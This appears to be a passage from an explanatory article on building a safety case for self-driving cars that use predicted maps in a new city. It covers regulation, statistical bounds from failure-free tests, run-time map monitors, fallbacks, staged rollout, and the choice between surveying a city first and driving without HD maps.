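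The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced in March 2026 that it would begin writing one, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The US voted for the global regulation and is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of it, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline by giving its reasons in writing. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that a House transport bill would require manufacturers of autonomous trucks to make a safety case, but does not include a broader bill on automated vehicles.

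A company entering an American city in December 2026 may therefore not have to give federal regulators evidence about its maps. State rules and possible liability after a crash still give it reasons to collect that evidence.

### The argument, claim by claim

For a car that depends on a predicted map, the part of the safety case about the new city could rest on six claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
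|---|---|---|
| The test streets were new to the model | distance from each test street to the nearest one used in training, pre-training or tuning | engineers fixed errors found on those streets, then reported a second score from them |
| Results are given per city, with the worst one | map scores and critical failures for every held-out city | the new city differs from all of them in markings, driving side or cameras |
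| The team knows why accuracy drops | an experiment that changes one thing at a time | a remedy aimed at that cause doesn't help on fresh streets |
| The car notices a bad map while driving | share of real map errors that the check caught in the new city | the check and the model share a prior, training data or position estimate |
| A fallback exists | road tests with the map wrong or missing | the fallback needs the map that has just failed |
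| Entry is staged | limits and exit criteria written before each stage | a stage adds roads, hours or speeds that the earlier ones didn't test |

Once engineers have used a street to guide a repair, it no longer counts as new and can't support the first claim. A company that labels 200 stretches of road in the new city should therefore keep half of them out of development and test on that half only once, with the software version that will go into the cars.

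For the second claim, the held-out-city folds give results for several cities, but each result comes from a separately trained copy of the model. The copy in the car is usually trained on all the cities. The folds are therefore evidence about the training method, and the company still has to test the finished model in the new city.

The worst city is also not a floor. If the new city and n tested cities were all random draws from the same population, each would be equally likely to score lowest. The chance that the new one does worse than every tested city would be:

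1 / (n + 1)

That is 25% with three tested cities and 14% with six.

A team can test the third claim by adding training data aimed at the suspected cause, such as worn paint. If errors then drop equally everywhere, the extra data helped for some other reason, and the team still doesn't know which streets to leave out of the ODD.

All six claims need a definition of failure that fits the driving task, since mAP does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. A team could define a critical failure as a map that would let the planner steer the vehicle into oncoming traffic, off the road or over a kerb within its stopping distance. The team should fix the definition before looking at the results, so that it is not tempted to reclassify awkward cases.

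### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model has no critical failures in n independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the test may have been lucky. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which such luck would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. With no critical failure in 150 independent scenes, the bound is about 2% per scene. With one failure, the bound would be 3.1%.

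The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose the team tested in three new cities, with 50 scenes of 20 seconds in each and two frames per second. None of the 6,000 frames shows a critical failure. The same test then gives three very different bounds:

| Unit | Number tested | Upper bound | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 6,000 | 0.05% | nothing useful, because the frames aren't independent |
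| Scene | 150 | 2% | further scenes in these three cities |
| City | 3 | 63% | the share of other cities in which the model would fail |

Neighbouring frames tend to be right or wrong together. A common approximation for the number of independent frames, with N frames in total, m frames per scene and a correlation r between frames of the same scene, is:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.9, the 6,000 frames are equivalent to about 166 independent frames. They are equivalent to only 293 even if the correlation is 0.5. Scenes can also be correlated if several drives pass the same junction, so the team should choose streets that are far apart.

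If a model is tested in six cities and fails in none, the 95% upper bound on the share of cities where it would fail is still 39%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 cities without a failure, and Argoverse 2 has only six cities. These figures also assume that the team can tell for certain whether a city passed. Fifty scenes without a failure leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate in that city, so the model could still fail once in every 20 or 30 scenes in a city that appears to have passed.

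The city calculation also assumes that the new city resembles a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. But companies tend to start in cities with good weather, wide roads and a welcoming local government, and leave the harder places for later. Results from six American cities chosen this way would provide little evidence about performance in Boston in winter and none about Singapore. The bound would be too optimistic in both cases, and no formula can correct it without information about how the cities differ.

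Testing in the new city avoids most of this difficulty, because the company then needs to know only whether the model works there, not whether it works in a typical city. 150 randomly chosen local scenes are better evidence of that than 150 scenes spread over three other cities. This is the main reason to insist on a local test, even for a model with excellent results elsewhere.

A bound of 2% per scene is still far too weak for a driverless car, because it allows one critical failure in every 50 scenes, or about every 17 minutes of driving. To show that failures occur in fewer than one scene in 10,000, or once in 56 hours, the team would need about 30,000 independent scenes without a failure. Labelling that many by hand would amount to mapping much of the city. The safety case therefore can't rest on map tests alone and also needs a way to catch the errors that remain.

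### Noticing a bad map on the road

A run-time monitor checks for signs that the current map is wrong. The simplest kind compares the predicted map with a prior. It locates the car on the prior, then compares features that both contain, such as the number of lanes, the direction of traffic and the position of the kerbs. If the two disagree over more than a short distance, it raises an alarm.

The errors this can catch depend on the prior. An SD map can expose an invented side road or a one-way street drawn in the wrong direction, but it lacks the exact lane positions needed to reveal a divider 0.8 m out of place. An old HD map or an aerial photograph can reveal that error if the car knows its position well. If the car's position may be off by 0.5 m and the photograph by another 0.3 m, an alarm set below 0.8 m could go off on correct maps.

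Comparing the model's map with a prior is much less useful if the model already takes that prior as an input. If a satellite image shows outdated paint, a model that relies on it may draw the old lane, and a monitor that uses the same image won't detect the error. A team with two priors could give one to the model, to help when a camera is blocked, and keep the other for the monitor as an independent check.

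Another kind of monitor compares maps from different sensors. Lidar measures distance directly, so it may be unaffected by glare or depth errors that corrupt the camera map. But two networks trained on the same streets can make the same errors. If their training data contains no roundabouts, both may map one as an ordinary crossroads. Their maps may also match because both networks memorised the place, or because both were trained on a reference map with the same mistake. Adding lidar to MapTRv2 didn't prevent its performance from falling on new streets, which suggests that a second sensor may not provide an independent check on unfamiliar roads.

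The effect on safety can be large. The chance of an unnoticed error is:

P(unnoticed error) = P(map is wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the map is wrong)

Suppose the map is dangerously wrong on one stretch of road in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of errors whose causes don't affect the monitor itself. If all errors were of that kind, one stretch in 20,000 would have an undetected error. But if 30% of the errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, it misses 33.5% of all errors (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05), and about one stretch in 3,000 has an undetected error.

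A team can avoid guessing at this overlap by measuring the monitor's miss rate on errors the model actually makes in the new city, because the measured rate already includes the overlap's effect. Finding enough errors is difficult. By the formula for clean tests, the monitor must catch 59 out of 59 independent dangerous errors to show that it misses fewer than 5%, and a good model may not make that many in months of driving. Engineers can insert artificial errors instead, but these may be easier to detect than real ones, just as artificially damaged maps proved easier to correct than real road changes.

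If the team did reach both figures, with bad maps in 2% of scenes and 5% of those unnoticed, 0.1% of scenes would have an unnoticed bad map, or one every five and a half hours. Because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined figure holds with only 90% confidence.

A monitor can also raise alarms when the map is correct. If the monitor in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of correct stretches, 100,000 stretches produce about 95 justified alarms and 999 false ones. If a car stopped for every alarm, more than nine in ten of its stops would be unnecessary. Milder responses, such as slowing down or keeping to the lane of the vehicle ahead, make frequent alarms easier to tolerate.

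The map can also be checked against other traffic, which depends less on the mapping data. If three cars in a row drive through a predicted road boundary, the boundary is probably wrong. If vehicles approach in a lane that the map assigns to the car's own direction, either the map is wrong or those vehicles are driving the wrong way. This check relies on vehicle detection, which degraded much less than mapping when Poh and colleagues retrained SparseDrive for new streets. It doesn't work on an empty road. The model's uncertainty estimates can also help identify errors, if the team has checked their calibration in the new city.

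### Where the car goes when the map fails

Once the car detects a bad map, it needs a fallback. Under the UN rules, the fallback ends in a "mitigated risk condition", a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash. A Canadian proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space as examples.

Two of these depend on the map. To reach the shoulder, the car must know where the shoulder is and whether a cycle lane lies in between, and it may not know this if the map has just failed. Stopping in the lane requires much less information because the car can follow the path it has already checked, but a stopped car can block traffic. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of such cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA called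 this a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448, and rejected the view that these were rare exceptions. A fallback that often leaves cars stopped in the road could attract the same criticism.

A fallback can do less at higher speeds. Many mapping models cover the road up to 30 m ahead. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 39 m to stop. At 30 km/h it needs about 16 m. A company could therefore start in a new city at 30 km/h, so that the car can stop comfortably within the road it has already mapped. Higher speeds would require a model with a longer range or harder braking.

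Remote staff who see the camera images can also help, for example by telling the car that the yellow line is a parking restriction. But the mobile connection may be weakest where the car needs help, such as in a tunnel that also hides the road from satellites. The safety case should therefore assume that expected remote support sometimes won't arrive. A British paper for the UN group suggests rules for how a car should behave when this happens.

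A car can continue its journey after some alarms. Under the EU's valet parking rules, a car that briefly appears to have left its ODD because of a positioning error may carry on once it confirms it is back inside. A mapping monitor could work the same way, with the car slowing at the first sign of trouble and resuming speed when the next frames agree. The team would have to show that slowing down is safe at junctions and on level crossings.

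### Entering in stages

Staged entry lets a company collect evidence in the new city while limiting the harm that a wrong map can do. One possible sequence is:

1. Human drivers drive the cars while the mapping model runs in the background. The team compares its maps with the sealed, labelled stretches.
2. The car drives itself with a trained person at the controls. After each intervention, engineers rerun the recording to find out what the car would have done.
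3. The car drives without a person at the controls on a small set of tested roads, in good weather and at low speed.
4. The company adds roads, speeds and conditions one at a time.

For each step, the team should write down in advance what it needs to see before moving on and what would make it go back. People outside the team should be able to check these criteria, so the first step could require "no critical failures in 150 new scenes" but not "the engineers are satisfied".

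US rules for exempted vehicles follow a similar pattern. Some driverless designs need an exemption from federal standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. NHTSA now attaches operating permissions to these exemptions and can widen the permissions later, so a company can start with a small, low-speed service. The scheme doesn't cover cars that already meet the standards, so their makers have to stage their own rollouts or follow state rules.

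A staged rollout can make a system look safer than it is. A company naturally starts on its easiest roads, so a clean record there is weak evidence that the system can handle the five-way junctions left for later. A safety driver who takes over early prevents crashes, but the team then can't learn which errors would have mattered unless it reruns those situations. Retraining the model for the new city could also make it worse in an old one, so the company has to repeat its tests in both after each retraining.

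Crashes are too rare, and counted too late, to guide the early stages. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems nationwide. That total isn't a rate, because it doesn't account for the distance driven, and it doesn't show how many crashes involved a wrong map. Near misses are more frequent than crashes. The European Commission told the UN group that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving quite well in American road data. This measure scored 0.883, where 1 is ideal and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

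But that kind of indicator would miss many map errors. For example, a car driving on the wrong side of an empty street is still a safe distance from other vehicles. A company that relies on predicted maps should also count how often the prediction for a lane changes, how often other vehicles drive in ways that don't match the map, and how often the monitor raises an alarm. A sudden rise in these counts in one district would be a reason to suspend service there before anyone is hurt.

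### Mapping first or driving without an HD map

Waymo surveys an area in detail and tests there before opening its driverless taxi service to passengers. Its cars combine the stored map with live data from cameras, lidar and radar. Tesla and the British company Wayve are developing systems meant to drive without a pre-built HD map, and Tesla's relies on cameras.

Supporters of mapping a city first can cite most of the evidence on online mapping. A survey team can correct the map before any car relies on it, and the car doesn't have to interpret an unfamiliar junction in a fraction of a second. In the simulation by Casas and colleagues, the car entered oncoming traffic less than half as often when it had the true map and route. The survey also gives the company labelled data from local streets for testing everything else.

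Critics object to the cost of surveying each city and keeping the map current. They also point out that the car still has to recognise when the map is wrong, such as when a fire engine is parked across the road or a work crew has closed a lane overnight. A car that handles such cases well must already be able to read an unmapped road to some extent, and the critics ask why it should not do so everywhere.

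The case for driving without HD maps is that one system could serve many cities at little extra cost and detect the road as it is now. A large fleet can also supply training images from far more places than any public dataset. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN group that end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, respond flexibly to traffic and are cheaper to deploy because they depend less on HD maps. Japan also warned that engineers have little insight into the network's decisions and may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause.

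A system that draws an explicit map is somewhat easier to inspect, because an engineer can see when a divider is missing. This doesn't fully resolve Japan's concern, since some models steer off the road shown on their own map.

The large accuracy losses on new streets that critics of this strategy cite come from models trained on a few square kilometres, so we can't tell from them how much a system trained on millions of drives would lose. A company could answer these critics by leaving several cities out of its training data and publishing the results for each, including the worst. A video of a smooth drive through a new city is much weaker evidence. Even a trouble-free hour in each of 100 randomly chosen cities would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of such hours contain a failure, which could still mean one every 34 hours.

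The presence of a driver also affects what a system's record can show. Under UN rules, according to a text on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because it must manage every situation reasonably expected in its ODD. A driver assistance system leaves the responsibility with the driver. Tesla has sold its driving software to car owners as a supervised system, so the owners' attention partly accounts for its millions of uneventful kilometres. Although Tesla's system does not use an HD map, the company introduced its Austin taxi service in stages. At launch in 2025, it limited the service to part of the city and put an employee in each car.

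Both strategies need accurate local reference data, although they differ in what the car uses to drive. A company that drives without an HD map could survey 150 stretches of road in each new city, each 100 m long and chosen at random from the roads it intends to use, for a total of 15 km. The cars would never load the resulting map. The team would use it to measure the model's errors, set the alarms and decide which junctions to leave out at first.
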